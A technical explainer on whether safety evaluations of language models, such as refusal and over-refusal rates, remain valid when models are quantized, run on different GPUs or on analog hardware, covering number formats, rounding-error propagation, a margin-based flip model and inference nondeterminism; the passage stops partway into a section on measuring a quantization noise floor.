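# Do Safety Evaluations Carry Over to Reduced-Precision and Analog Hardware?

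## What a safety evaluation tests and what changes with the hardware

A safety evaluation of a language model measures how the model behaves on prompts that could draw out harmful, biased or otherwise unwanted text. The evaluation always runs on a particular implementation, which stores the model's numbers in a certain format and multiplies and adds them in a certain order on a certain processor. Many people use the model in a different implementation. A company may serve it with 8-bit arithmetic to save money, a hobbyist may run a 4-bit copy on a laptop, and some research groups run neural networks on chips that compute with electric currents or light.

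W denotes the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. An evaluator runs W on one implementation and finds, for example, that the model complies with 3% of harmful requests. A deployer runs W on another implementation, or runs a rounded copy of it, and wants to rely on the 3% figure. The question is when that is justified. The digital reference is the model as the evaluator tested it, on digital hardware and usually at 16-bit precision. A build is a specific deployed version, with its own number format, rounding method and software.

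The deployed model often differs from the one that was evaluated. Kaya (2026) notes in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies of the evaluated model, often made by a third party with a single command. Kadadekar (2026) writes in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* that many deployment pipelines first check whether a compressed model is still useful and, if it is, shorten or postpone the safety tests. Ferrara (2026) argues in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* that an evaluation is valid only for the artifact it was run on, and that this matters in practice because laws such as the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 rely on evaluations. He also writes that almost every widely used model is compressed, but gives no figures.

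For some models, the low-precision version is the original. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (Kadvani, Faujdar and Tallam, 2026) notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b went through the last stage of training with most of its weights already in a 4-bit format.

### From weights to a reply

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Most of the work in a layer is matrix multiplication: each output number is a sum of the input numbers, each multiplied by its own weight. The vectors that travel between layers are the activations. The last layer produces one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

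p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next. Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest logit. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a higher "temperature" setting makes unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn.

Each token becomes part of the input for all later ones. A reply that opens with "Sure" tends to continue differently from one that opens with "Sorry", so a small change in two nearly equal logits can determine whether the model refuses or answers. Greedy decoding removes random sampling, but differences in arithmetic can still change the output. When Kaya regenerated 100 replies from unchanged 16-bit weights in the same software, all 100 matched token for token in both models tested.

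### How evaluators score safety

The simplest score is the refusal rate, the share of prompts that the model declines. Testers who attack a model usually report an attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the fraction of attacks judged to have drawn out undesirable behaviour. An attack can be a plain harmful request or a jailbreak, a prompt reworked to get around the model's safety training.

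A model that refused every request would get perfect results on both scores but be useless, so careful evaluations also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. XSTest, a common test of over-refusal, has 250 safe prompts. Kaya found that Llama-3.2-3B, running at 16 bits, fully or partly refused 17.2% of them.

A safety evaluation needs a way to decide whether a reply counts as harmful. Early studies searched replies for phrases like "I cannot". Most studies now use a judge, a second language model that reads the request and the reply and assigns a label. For *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025), Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues had five linguists sort replies into safe, unsafe, ambiguous and error. The error label covers gibberish and repetition, which matters for compressed models because a broken reply is neither a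 refusal nor a harmful answer. Their judge model agreed with the human labels 92% of the time.

Other studies found judge models less reliable. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a preprint, human labellers checked 6,642 replies to harmful requests, many of them disguised by an attack. Four judge models did little better than chance at matching the human labels. These were hard cases because another judge had already flagged every reply as harmful, so the result is weak evidence of how judges perform on ordinary replies. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges recognise explicit violence better than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

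When a judge scores both the reference and the build, its mistakes cancel only if it errs equally often on both. Its error rate can differ if the build writes in a slightly different style or takes longer to get to the point. In Kaya's main test, the judge labeled 21.1% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies harmful, while human labels implied a rate of 38.3%. Much of the difference came from replies that hit a length limit just as they began to comply.

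Chouldechova and colleagues write a model's response as R = L(P; φ), where P is the prompt and φ is the system's settings, including the system prompt, temperature and decoding scheme. They do not list number format or chip, but both belong in φ by the same reasoning. A measured rate is an estimate for one value of φ, and changing the hardware at deployment changes that value.

### Number formats

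FP32, the traditional format for scientific computing on graphics processors, uses 32 bits for each number, with one for the sign, eight for an exponent that sets the scale, and 23 for the fraction. That gives about seven significant decimal digits. BF16 has the same sign and exponent bits but only seven fraction bits, so it covers almost the same range with two to three significant digits. Most open models are released in BF16, and most evaluations of them use it.

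There are many number formats smaller than 16 bits. The *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification* (Darvish Rouhani, Garegrat et al., 2023) describes a family of them agreed on by seven companies, including AMD, Intel and NVIDIA. It uses two layouts of FP8, the 8-bit floating-point format. One has four exponent bits and three fraction bits and reaches ±448. The other has five exponent bits and two fraction bits, and reaches ±57,344 in coarser steps. INT8 is an integer format with evenly spaced values. FP4, the 4-bit floating-point format, can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives.

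A 4-bit floating-point number can take only eight magnitudes, too few for a whole matrix, so 4-bit formats attach a shared scale to each small block of numbers. MXFP4 gives every 32 numbers one 8-bit scale, which must be a power of two. NVIDIA's *Introducing NVFP4 for Efficient and Accurate Low-Precision Inference* describes a format with blocks of 16 and scales that aren't limited to powers of two, so each scale fits its block more closely. NVIDIA reports an accuracy loss of 1% or less compared with FP8 on one large model, but this is the vendor's own figure and measures capability, not refusal.

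Q4_K_M is a format from llama.cpp, a free program for running models on ordinary computers. Its main type of block holds 256 weights. Modular's documentation page *block_Q4_K* lists the block's contents: 128 bytes of 4-bit values, 12 bytes of 6-bit scales and minimums for smaller groups, and a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit minimum for the whole block. That makes 144 bytes, or 4.5 bits per weight. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) also gives about 4.5 for Q4_K_M as a whole, but the format keeps some matrices at higher precision, and Kaya's builds came to 5.00.

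| Format | Bits for each number | Shared among numbers | Bits per number in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | nothing | 32 |
| BF16 | 16 | nothing | 16 |
| FP8, INT8 | 8 | a scale, for a block, a row or a whole matrix | 8 to about 8.5 |
| MXFP4 | 4 | 8-bit scale per 32 | 4.25 |
| NVFP4 | 4 | 8-bit scale per 16, and a 32-bit scale per matrix | 4.5 |
| Q4_K_M | 4, more in some matrices | scales and minimums at two levels | about 4.5 to 5 |

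"4-bit" on a label therefore leaves a good deal open.

### Rounding a group of weights

Quantization means storing or computing numbers with fewer bits by rounding them to a small set of values. Suppose a group of weights runs from −0.8 to 0.7. Four bits give 16 codes, 0 to 15, and 16 evenly spaced values across that range lie 0.1 apart. Kurt writes the reconstruction of a weight from its code q as

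ŵ = s·q + m

Here the step s is 0.1 and the minimum m is −0.8. A weight of 0.23 lies 10.3 steps above the minimum. The quantizer rounds that to code 10, and the build computes with −0.8 + 10 × 0.1 = 0.2. No weight in the group changes by more than half a step, 0.05. With 8 bits there are 256 values, so the step shrinks to 1.5/255 (about 0.006) and the largest change is about 0.003.

The rounding error, E, is the quantized weights minus the original weights, W. For a weight of 0.23 rounded to 0.20, the error is −0.03. A layer that should compute Wx for an input x now computes (W + E)x, so its output is off by Ex, and the next layer takes that output as its input.

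One outlying weight can make rounding less accurate for the rest of its group. Adding a weight of 2.2 to the example doubles the range to 3.0 and raises the step to 0.2, so rounding can now move every other weight by up to 0.1. A weight of 0.3, which the original grid held exactly, falls halfway between 0.2 and 0.4. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026), a survey, treats these outliers as the main obstacle at 4 bits, because the scale has to cover the largest weight in the group. Smaller groups limit the damage but need more scales, which account for the extra fractions of a bit in the table.

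Quantizers differ in how they choose the codes:

- Round-to-nearest takes the closest available value for each weight, as in the example.
- GPTQ uses sample text to choose the codes so that a layer's output, rather than each separate weight, stays close to the original.
- AWQ first rescales the channels that receive large activations, so that rounding does less harm there.

All three can write files of exactly the same format and size, with different E.

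### Weights, activations and the cache

The example rounds only the weights, a scheme engineers call W4A16. The weights are stored in 4 bits, and the processor expands them back to 16 bits before multiplying them with 16-bit activations. This reduces memory use and makes the model faster. For a 14-billion-parameter model on an NVIDIA A100, Kadvani and colleagues list a drop in memory use from 28 GB to about 10 GB and a little over twice the speed when the model serves one user at a time.

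W8A8 rounds the activations too, so that the multiplication runs in 8 bits. Activations depend on the prompt, so their rounding error does too, while the error in the weights is fixed once they have been rounded. Activations also contain more extreme outliers than weights do. *any4* (2025), a paper on 4-bit number formats, reports a better balance of accuracy and speed from rounding only the weights to 4 bits than from rounding both weights and activations.

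The KV cache is a third target for rounding. It holds the key and value vectors that a language model has computed for all earlier tokens and uses to generate the next one. In a long conversation, the cache takes up a lot of memory. *RTP-LLM* (2026) describes Alibaba's serving engine, which rounds these vectors to 8 or 4 bits as it generates them. Even if the weights are bit-for-bit identical to the evaluated ones, the model then computes something slightly different, and the number of rounded vectors it uses grows with the conversation.

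Processors can also run the same model file differently. The serving program vLLM multiplies in 8 bits when it runs an FP8 file on NVIDIA's Hopper chips. On the older Ampere chips, Kadvani and colleagues explain, it treats the same file as weight-only. The Darvish Rouhani specification lets hardware makers choose the internal precision of a sum of products and the order of the additions, so two chips can both comply with the standard and return results that differ in their last digits.

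### Analog and photonic hardware

A digital chip may round 0.23 to 0.2, but whatever its number format, it then uses exactly 0.2 every time. Analog in-memory computing (AIMC) stores weights as the conductances of memory devices arranged in a grid. To multiply a vector by the weight matrix, the chip applies the vector as voltages. Each device passes a current proportional to voltage times conductance, and the currents add up along shared wires. Photonic chips do something similar with light, and hold weights in settings that control its phase or brightness. In both cases the weight is a physical quantity that the chip can set only approximately and that may change afterwards. A non-ideality is any physical effect that makes the result differ from the intended calculation. Some of these effects vary between chips and some vary over time, so two chips programmed with the same weights can be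 different builds, and a chip may change slightly in the months after it is tested.

### Three meanings of "carries over"

In the strictest sense, a safety result carries over if the build gives the same answer as the reference on every prompt. "Same answer" could mean identical text, but for safety the label (refused or complied, safe or unsafe) usually matters more. A flip is a label that differs between build and reference on the same prompt, and churn is the share of prompts that flip. In a looser sense, the result carries over if the build and reference have the same rates, even if their labels differ on individual prompts. The shift is the net change in a rate. In a third sense, the result carries over if the build and reference lead to the same decision. For example, if a developer releases a model only when it complies with at most 5% of harmful requests, both must meet that limit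 or both must exceed it.

If b prompts flip from refusal to compliance and c flip the other way, out of n, then

churn = (b + c)/n and shift = (b − c)/n

The shift can never exceed the churn in size, but it can be much smaller. Suppose the reference answers 40 of 1,000 harmful prompts, which is within the 5% limit. One build also answers 40, but 30 of those are prompts the reference refused, and it refuses 30 that the reference answered. Its churn is 6%, but its shift is zero, so it also passes. Another build answers the original 40 and 15 more. Its churn is only 1.5%, but it fails because it answers 5.5% of the prompts.

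Real builds can look like the first of these. Kaya compared 8-bit builds of three small chat models with their 16-bit references, using harmful requests with the first words of a compliant reply already filled in. Depending on the model, 7% to 35% of the replies matched the reference token for token. The judged label flipped on 3.0% to 10.1% of prompts, but the overall rate shifted by only −1.2 to +0.7 percentage points, and none of the shifts was distinguishable from zero. The study is an unreviewed preprint, and the forced openings probably increase the number of flips, since they leave many replies close to the border between complying and refusing. But it shows that an overall rate can carry over, within the precision of the test, even when the results on individual prompts do not.

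Whether individual results or only overall rates must carry over depends on how the evaluation is used. If a team has found a dangerous request and trained the model to refuse it, the model must still refuse that request on the new hardware, which an unchanged average refusal rate doesn't guarantee. Comparing two models' refusal rates requires only that the rates carry over.

Comparing a measured rate with a threshold raises a different problem, which is sampling error. For a rate p on n independent prompts, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). The second build above, with 55 compliant replies in 1,000, has a rate of 5.5% with a standard error of 0.7 points, so its true rate could easily be under the 5% limit. There is much stronger evidence that it complies more often than its reference, because all 15 flips were toward compliance. If flips in the two directions were equally likely, all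 15 would go the same way only about once in 16,000 trials. A deployer can therefore have strong evidence that a build has changed and still not know whether it passes.

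## How a rounding error becomes a different answer

Rounding moves a weight by at most half the gap between adjacent representable values, far too little to change a reply by itself. But each output of a layer combines thousands of rounded weights, and the error passes through dozens of layers. Much of the error cancels along the way, and the rest can change the answer only where the model was close enough to giving a different one.

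### Adding up the errors

Suppose the step is s and every error between −s/2 and s/2 is equally likely. The error in one weight then has mean zero and variance s²/12. A layer's output is a sum of inputs times weights, so its error is the sum of x_i·e_i, where x_i is an input and e_i is the error in its weight. If the errors are independent, their variances add:

variance = (s²/12) · Σ x_i²

With 4,096 inputs of size 1 and s = 0.01, the standard deviation of the total error is about 0.18. If all 4,096 errors were as large as possible and had the same sign, the total would be 20.5, more than a hundred times as much. The 0.18 figure assumes that the errors are independent, so that they largely cancel.

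Rounding errors can be biased, or can depend on the weights or on each other. If they average 0.0005 instead of zero, a tenth of the largest possible error, they add 2 to the sum, because the total from a constant bias grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while random error grows only with the square root of that number. An outlier among the activations also limits cancellation. If one input is 100 instead of 1, the standard deviation rises to 0.34, and the error in that input's weight accounts for 71% of the variance. At 4 bits, many small weights round to exactly zero, so each one's error equals the original weight with its sign reversed. GPTQ deliberately makes the errors depend on each other by adjusting other weights to compensate after it rounds one.

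Since the weight errors are fixed, two prompts that produce similar activations get similar output errors, and a longer conversation doesn't average them away.

### From a layer to the logits

While the rounding errors are small, the change they cause in the logits is close to a plain sum over the model's matrices:

Δz ≈ Σ_l J_l E_l x_l

Here x_l is the input to matrix l, E_l is the rounding error in that matrix, and J_l describes how strongly the logits respond to a small change in the matrix's output. A sum of many small, mostly unrelated terms tends toward a bell curve, which is the usual reason for treating the error as Gaussian.

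Some prompts get much larger errors than others. In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied 3- and 4-bit methods and found that some examples had large errors across methods. They attribute this to a normalization step that rescales the vectors between layers, magnifying small vectors and the errors in them. In the last layer of Llama3-70B, the correlation between the size of an example's activations and its quantization error reached −0.8.

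Rounding errors can no longer be treated as small at very low precision. Zhou, Cao and colleagues, in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, distinguish a gradual loss of precision, which leaves the model's computational patterns intact, from a collapse of the computation itself. They link this difference to the sharp drop in performance that usually comes at 2 bits. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, found that 94% to 100% of next-token choices changed at 2 bits.

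### The flip model

The margin m is the gap between the scores of the model's top two options. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) gives two exact conditions. The top two options swap places if the runner-up gains more than m on the leader, and the model's choice stays the same if no option's score moves by more than m/2. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) uses a similar condition for accept-or-reject answers in medicine.

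To get a probability from this, one has to assume a distribution for the change in the margin. The simplest choice is Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ, independent of m. The decision flips when the noise carries the margin past zero, so

P(flip | m) = Φ(−|m|/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, a margin of 0.2 flips about 34% of the time, a margin of 1 about 2.3% of the time, and a margin of 3 about once in a billion.

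Greedy decoding is deterministic for a particular build and prompt, so the probability is the share of prompts with the same margin that will flip. The one-in-a-billion figure also relies on the far tail, where the bell-curve assumption is weakest.

### From one token to a whole reply

In a 128-token reply, the model makes 128 such choices. If each one independently has a 1% probability of changing, the chance that none changes is 0.99^128, or 28%. About 72% of replies therefore diverge somewhere, and from that point the two versions of the model are continuing different texts.

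One percent is a realistic rate. Near the top of the logit range, adjacent BF16 values are 0.0625 to 0.25 apart, so the top two tokens can tie exactly, and almost any disturbance can then decide which one is chosen. Felicio found such ties at 0.15% to 6.21% of greedy steps, depending on the model and text, with a median of 1.16%.

The risk is higher where the model is already uncertain about the next token. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) compared the next-token probabilities of quantized and full-precision models on the same text, and found that the difference between them had a correlation of 0.92 with the full-precision model's uncertainty. At an uncertain point, the noise can change the next token to "Wait" or "But", which starts a new branch of reasoning.

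As Kaya's 8-bit builds showed, most divergences don't change whether a reply is safe, since a refusal can be worded in many ways. The safety label depends mostly on the few tokens where the model could either refuse or comply, and the flip model applies to the margins at those tokens.

### Tests of the model

Reward models score replies, and developers use them to train chat models or to pick the best of several answers. In the preprint *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) tested the formula on eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They compared each model's choices at 16 bits with those of its 4-bit builds on a benchmark of 2,985 pairs of replies. The margin is the difference between the scores of the two replies in a pair, and σ is the standard deviation of the change in that margin between 16 and 4 bits. They measured σ on half of the pairs and used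 it to predict the flip rate on the other half.

The formula correctly predicted where the flips would occur. In 30 combinations of model and quantizer, 88.9% to 100% of the flips had margins smaller than 2σ. But the formula predicted too many flips in all 30, typically by 20% to 45%.

The changes often barely affected overall accuracy. In an NF4 build of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model (NF4 is another 4-bit format), 119 decisions flipped, but accuracy fell by only 0.03 points because 60 went from right to wrong and 59 from wrong to right. The flips didn't always cancel out, though. In an FP4 build of the smallest Qwen3 model, accuracy fell by 5.49 points.

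Larger models had fewer decisions at risk. In Qwen3 models quantized to NF4, the share of margins within 2σ fell from 24.9% at 0.6 billion parameters to 7.0% at 8 billion. If refusals behave the same way, safety tests on small models will tend to overstate how often refusal decisions change in large ones.

The formula did worse on language models that judge which of two replies is better. For one 3-billion-parameter judge, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, but 37.6% did. Many of the extra flips had margins of 3σ to 5σ, where a bell curve predicts almost none. A 4-bit build of a stronger judge changed 6.37% of its decisions, but its accuracy moved by only 0.07 points, so an accuracy check would have missed these changes.

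The same concentration near the border appears in speaker verification, where a system compares two voice recordings and accepts a claimed identity if their similarity exceeds a threshold. In *On Low-Bit Quantization Errors in Speaker Verification*, Leguillier, Matrouf and colleagues (2026) rounded two such networks to 4, 3 and 2 bits. Harmful flips clustered near the full-precision threshold, even though the researchers had retrained the networks with rounding in place, which changed the weights by more than rounding error. On familiar kinds of recordings, the smaller network's equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common) averaged 1.23% at full precision, 1.28% at 4 bits, 1.30% at 3 bits and 1.46% at 2 bits.

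Quantization can also flip confident decisions, though rarely. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) examined a larger set of decisions, from models that return a probability for each option in a fixed list. For one model, the reference gave its top option a probability below 0.7 on 16.3% of the questions. These questions accounted for all of the flips in a Q8_0 build (llama.cpp's 8-bit format), 90% of those in a Q4_K_M build and 86% of those in an NVFP4 build. But the NVFP4 build also flipped 11 of the 18,125 questions on which the reference was at least 90% confident, including one at 96.9%. With two options, those confidences correspond to margins of 2.2 and 3.4. At that rate, about 0.06%, a million equally confident decisions would include about 600 flips.

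There is some evidence from safety tests too. Hua, Lotfi and Chen, in *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, found that uncertain responses to bias questions were 3 to 11 times more likely to change than confident ones.

*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) also uses the model to predict that a flip should promote the runner-up, so a quantized model should mostly repeat mistakes that the original already made occasionally. The paper tested this with AI agents that call software tools by name. The patterns of wrong tool names before and after quantization had a correlation of 0.97, and only 0.18% of the failures were new. If harmful replies follow the same rule, an evaluator could find many of a build's likely failures by sampling the reference repeatedly on the same prompts.

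### Do margins shrink?

The flip model treats the change in a margin as noise around zero. In *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*, Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) propose that margins also shrink. Working from that paper's abstract, Khan and Tiwari (2026) describe its rule in *Sirius-Tiamat* as m′ ≈ c·m + b, with c usually below one, and report that the fitted line predicts flip rates for sixteen language models.

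Shrinking the margin doesn't change the answer by itself, since going from 1 to 0.8 leaves the same option ahead. But a smaller margin is easier for noise to reverse. With σ = 0.5, this shrinkage raises the flip probability from 2.3% to 5.5%.

Khan and Tiwari tested the rule on Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that reads a text and a question and chooses among listed options. They fitted a line to its margins before and after rounding, on synthetic test items:

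| Weights | Slope c | Offset b | Spread around the line | Decisions that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 1.00 | −0.02 | 0.14 | 0.5% |
| 6-bit | 0.99 | +0.04 | 0.43 | 1.5% |
| 5-bit | 1.01 | −0.10 | 0.74 | 2.9% |
| 4-bit | 1.01 | −0.43 | 1.30 | 5.4% |
| 3-bit | 0.95 | −1.23 | 2.47 | 15.3% |

At 4 and 3 bits, these margins moved down by a roughly constant amount. The slope stays close to one, which shows that they didn't shrink in proportion to their size. Between 6 and 4 bits, the spread tripled and flips rose a little more than threefold, roughly as the flip model predicts.

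The two findings come from different kinds of model and may not conflict. In *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs Under Parallel Decoding*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain that noise can lower margins even when it has no consistent direction. They studied models that fill in several blanks of a text at once. When there are many candidate tokens, noise usually raises the logit of at least one alternative, which reduces the top token's margin over the strongest alternative. In one 4-bit build, the gap between the top two logits shrank by 26%, while the overall spread of the logits stayed the same. Khan and Tiwari measured each margin against the best other option after rounding, so this effect could explain part of the downward shift they found.

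Felicio avoided the problem by following the same two tokens before and after compression. Across 372 compressed or perturbed versions of language models, the median share of close margins that moved down was 0.504, or about half. But this doesn't rule out proportional shrinkage, which would be hard to detect near a tie because shrinking a margin of 0.3 by 10% changes it by only 0.03.

Other measurements also conflict on the direction of the change. *HiFA4* (2026) found that direct 4-bit attention narrowed the gap between the top two logits, even on questions that the model still answered correctly. *Precision-Induced Miscalibration* instead reports that low-precision models gave right answers but overstated their confidence. Shewale and colleagues found that margins shrank in some reward models, but accounting for this didn't improve their predictions of which decisions would flip.

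Shrinking the gaps between logits has the same effect as raising the temperature, so it matters more when the software samples tokens at random. With two options, a refusal that leads by 3 logits leaves a 4.7% chance of compliance. If the lead shrinks to 2.4, the chance rises to 8.3%, although greedy decoding would still refuse every time.

### What this predicts for refusals

Under the flip model, rounding changes borderline refusals but not firm ones, so the share of flipped decisions a test finds depends on its prompts. When Laya was tested on items like its training data, 4% of margins were below 1 and a 4-bit build flipped 4.3% of decisions. On public benchmark questions in a format absent from its training data, 59% of margins were below 1 and the same build flipped 21.4% of decisions. If jailbreaks work by bringing the model close to the border between refusing and complying, a test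 made up of blatantly harmful requests may find few flipped decisions in a build that changes many of its answers to jailbreaks.

Predicting the shift in a refusal rate takes more information. Let m be positive when the model leans toward refusing and negative when it leans toward complying, and let ρ(m) be the share of prompts per logit of margin. Averaging the flip model over all prompts gives, for small σ,

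churn ≈ 0.8 · ρ(0) · σ

shift toward compliance ≈ ½ · ρ′(0) · σ²

where ρ′(0) is the slope of ρ at the border. Suppose ρ is 5% per logit at the border and rises by 2 points per logit on the refusal side. With σ = 0.5, the churn is about 2% and the shift is 0.25 points. Doubling σ doubles the churn to 4% and quadruples the shift to 1 point. Mild rounding should thus cause churn with hardly any shift, and a shift should appear as the rounding gets coarser.

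Some measured results fit this pattern. *Chinese Decision* (2026) compared 8-bit builds of three small models with their 16-bit originals on 307,900 decisions. About 1% of the decisions changed, but accuracy moved by at most 0.018 points. Among the reward models, replacing NF4 with the coarser FP4 in Qwen3-1.7B raised churn by half, from 3.58% to 5.43%, and nearly tripled the accuracy loss, from 0.97 to 2.61 points. Other pairs of builds follow the pattern less closely.

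The direction of the shift depends on which side of the border has more prompts near it. A model that refuses almost every harmful request probably has more narrow refusals than narrow compliances, so noise that favors neither answer would make it comply more often. On harmless requests the balance is reversed, so the same noise would produce more over-refusal. The FP4 build of the smallest Qwen3 reward model shows the effect of unequal numbers. It flipped 27% of the previously wrong decisions and only 10% of the previously right ones, but accuracy fell because there were seven times as many right ones.

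An error with a consistent direction would flip answers only one way. If rounding lowered the lead of refusal over compliance by 0.4 on every prompt, all refusals with a lead below 0.4 would become compliance and no compliance would become refusal. Khan and Tiwari's offset is not evidence of such an error, because it lowers the lead of whichever option the model prefers. The quantizer could still introduce a consistent direction. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection* warns that calibrating on ordinary sample text can keep the average error low but miss the activations that control whether a model treats a question as answerable. When Shewale and colleagues gave their reward models persuasive wrong answers, plain 4-bit rounding caused 146 harmful flips and 54 helpful ones in models below 8 billion parameters, while NF4 had the opposite effect in a second family of models. Zero-mean noise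 alone doesn't determine which way a refusal rate will move. Finding out requires measuring the rate on the build itself, or running an experiment that compares the build's rounding error with random noise of the same size.

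## How much digital inference varies with the weights unchanged

On ordinary graphics processors (GPUs), a 16-bit model often doesn't give the same answer to a prompt every time, even with identical weights and greedy decoding. Its reply can change on another type of GPU, or on the same GPU when the server is busier. If an evaluator uses such a model as the digital reference and attributes every flip to a new number format, the count will include some flips that would have happened anyway.

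### Why the order of addition matters

A floating-point processor rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. BF16 can represent 1 and about 1.0078, but nothing in between. If the processor adds the two small numbers first, it gets about 0.0043. That is more than half the gap, so adding 1.0 rounds up to about 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1.0 first, the result rounds back to 1.0, and the same happens when it adds 0.0027. In FP32, both orders give the same sum for these three numbers.

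To compute each output of a layer, a GPU splits a long sum into pieces, adds up each piece in parallel and then combines the partial sums. The program that carries out such an operation is called a kernel. Software libraries contain many kernels for the same operation, and these split the sum differently.

### What changes the order

Servers save time by running several users' requests together in a batch. The library chooses a kernel by the shape of the matrices, which depends on the number of requests. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that changing the batch size therefore changes the size and order of the pieces in which the kernel adds up numbers. Cankaya's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that results depended on the number of other requests but never on their content. On prompts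 longer than about 4,000 tokens, the number no longer affected how the model processed the prompt, though it could still affect the tokens the model generated afterwards.

Large models run on several GPUs at once. If each GPU holds a slice of every matrix, the number of GPUs affects how the sums are split. If each GPU holds a few whole layers instead, the sums stay the same, and Cankaya found identical outputs on one, two and four GPUs.

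Results also depend on the GPU. Its tensor cores, the units that multiply small blocks of numbers, add products in groups whose size and internal precision depend on the chip's design. GPUs also approximate exponentials and square roots. In Cankaya's tests, different cards of the same type gave identical results, as did NVIDIA's H100 and H200, which belong to the same generation, but the A100 and H100 didn't match. Software updates can also change results. Between versions 11.8 and 12.1 of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming toolkit, the activations in one 7-billion-parameter model changed by 1% to 5%.

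### Randomness and configuration

The results change because the number of other users changes the batch size, which looks random to a user who can't see the other requests. Many engineers blamed the unpredictable timing of parallel processors instead. Some kernels do use "atomic" additions, in which each thread adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order can differ every time. But a typical pass through a language model usually contains no such addition, according to the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025). Both Willison and *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) argue that most kernels return identical bits when they repeat the same operation.

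Cankaya's experiments support this. With the GPU type, software, number format, parallel layout and batch size fixed, repeated runs matched bit for bit, except with some integer-quantized models. Qwen3-8B, quantized with GPTQ, gave different results on repeated runs with a kernel that used atomic additions, but identical results with another kernel. Quantization can therefore add randomness that the 16-bit reference doesn't have, if the software runs the quantized weights through such a kernel.

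Thinking Machines Lab also released kernels that add in the same order at any batch size, and ran Qwen3-8B deterministically with them. LMSYS has built this approach into its serving engine, SGLang. The kernels make matrix multiplication about 20% slower. Results can still differ between GPU generations.

### How far the replies diverge

Yuan and colleagues ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters under greedy decoding in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The largest effect was in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model that writes long chains of thought. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, its accuracy had a standard deviation across the configurations of 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32. The length of its answers also varied, with an average standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. The two models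 that don't write long chains of thought had standard deviations below 2 points on the same test.

Nine points on a set of 30 problems is fewer than three answers. On MATH500, which has 500, the same model's text diverged on more than 90% of the problems, but its accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points. Most of the changes in wording either left the answer unchanged or cancelled out in the total.

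The flip model from the previous section also describes differences that arise with the weights unchanged. In the preprint *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared three models on an A100, an L40S and an H100. For 31% to 100% of the problems, depending on the model and benchmark, the greedy reply differed between at least two of the GPUs. On a single GPU, up to 25% of pairs of runs differed because the requests were batched differently.

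They then compared the margin between the top two tokens with the amount by which a change of GPU moved it. If ρ is the share of token choices per logit of margin near a tie, and Δ is the change in the margin, the probability that a token flips is roughly

p ≈ ½ · ρ · |Δ|

The factor of one half appears because only a change in one direction closes the gap. Measured values of ρ were between 0.06 and 0.17, and the median change in BF16 was 0.063. Taking ρ = 0.1 and the median change as typical gives p ≈ 0.3%. At that rate, about a third of 128-token replies and about 96% of 1,000-token replies would diverge somewhere. A fuller calculation using the measured distributions predicted divergence rates typically 1.5 times the actual ones.

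Under the formula, ten times more precision makes flips ten times rarer, but only exact agreement eliminates them. In BF16, the median margin at the first token that differed was 0.125, which is one rounding step for a logit between 16 and 32.

Cooper and colleagues also found divergence that came from the prompt. The standard prompt template for Llama-3.2 inserts the current date, so runs on different days gave the model different input. This alone made outputs diverge on up to 37.6% of prompts that would otherwise have matched. Anyone who tests a reference model one day and a quantized build the next could mistake this for an effect of quantization.

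These experiments measured changes in text and accuracy, not in refusals.

### The noise floor of a quantization comparison

Finding out how much quantization adds to this variation requires measuring both on the same questions. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, an unreviewed report from November 2026, measured both for two of Cloudflare's decision models, Clef-flash (9 billion parameters) and Clef (27 billion). Both models choose from a list of options and generate no text. The test used the first 200 questions from each of 12 public tasks, including customer-service intents, logical inference and tool use, for 2,400 decisions in total. All runs used a single NVIDIA GB10, a small desktop machine.

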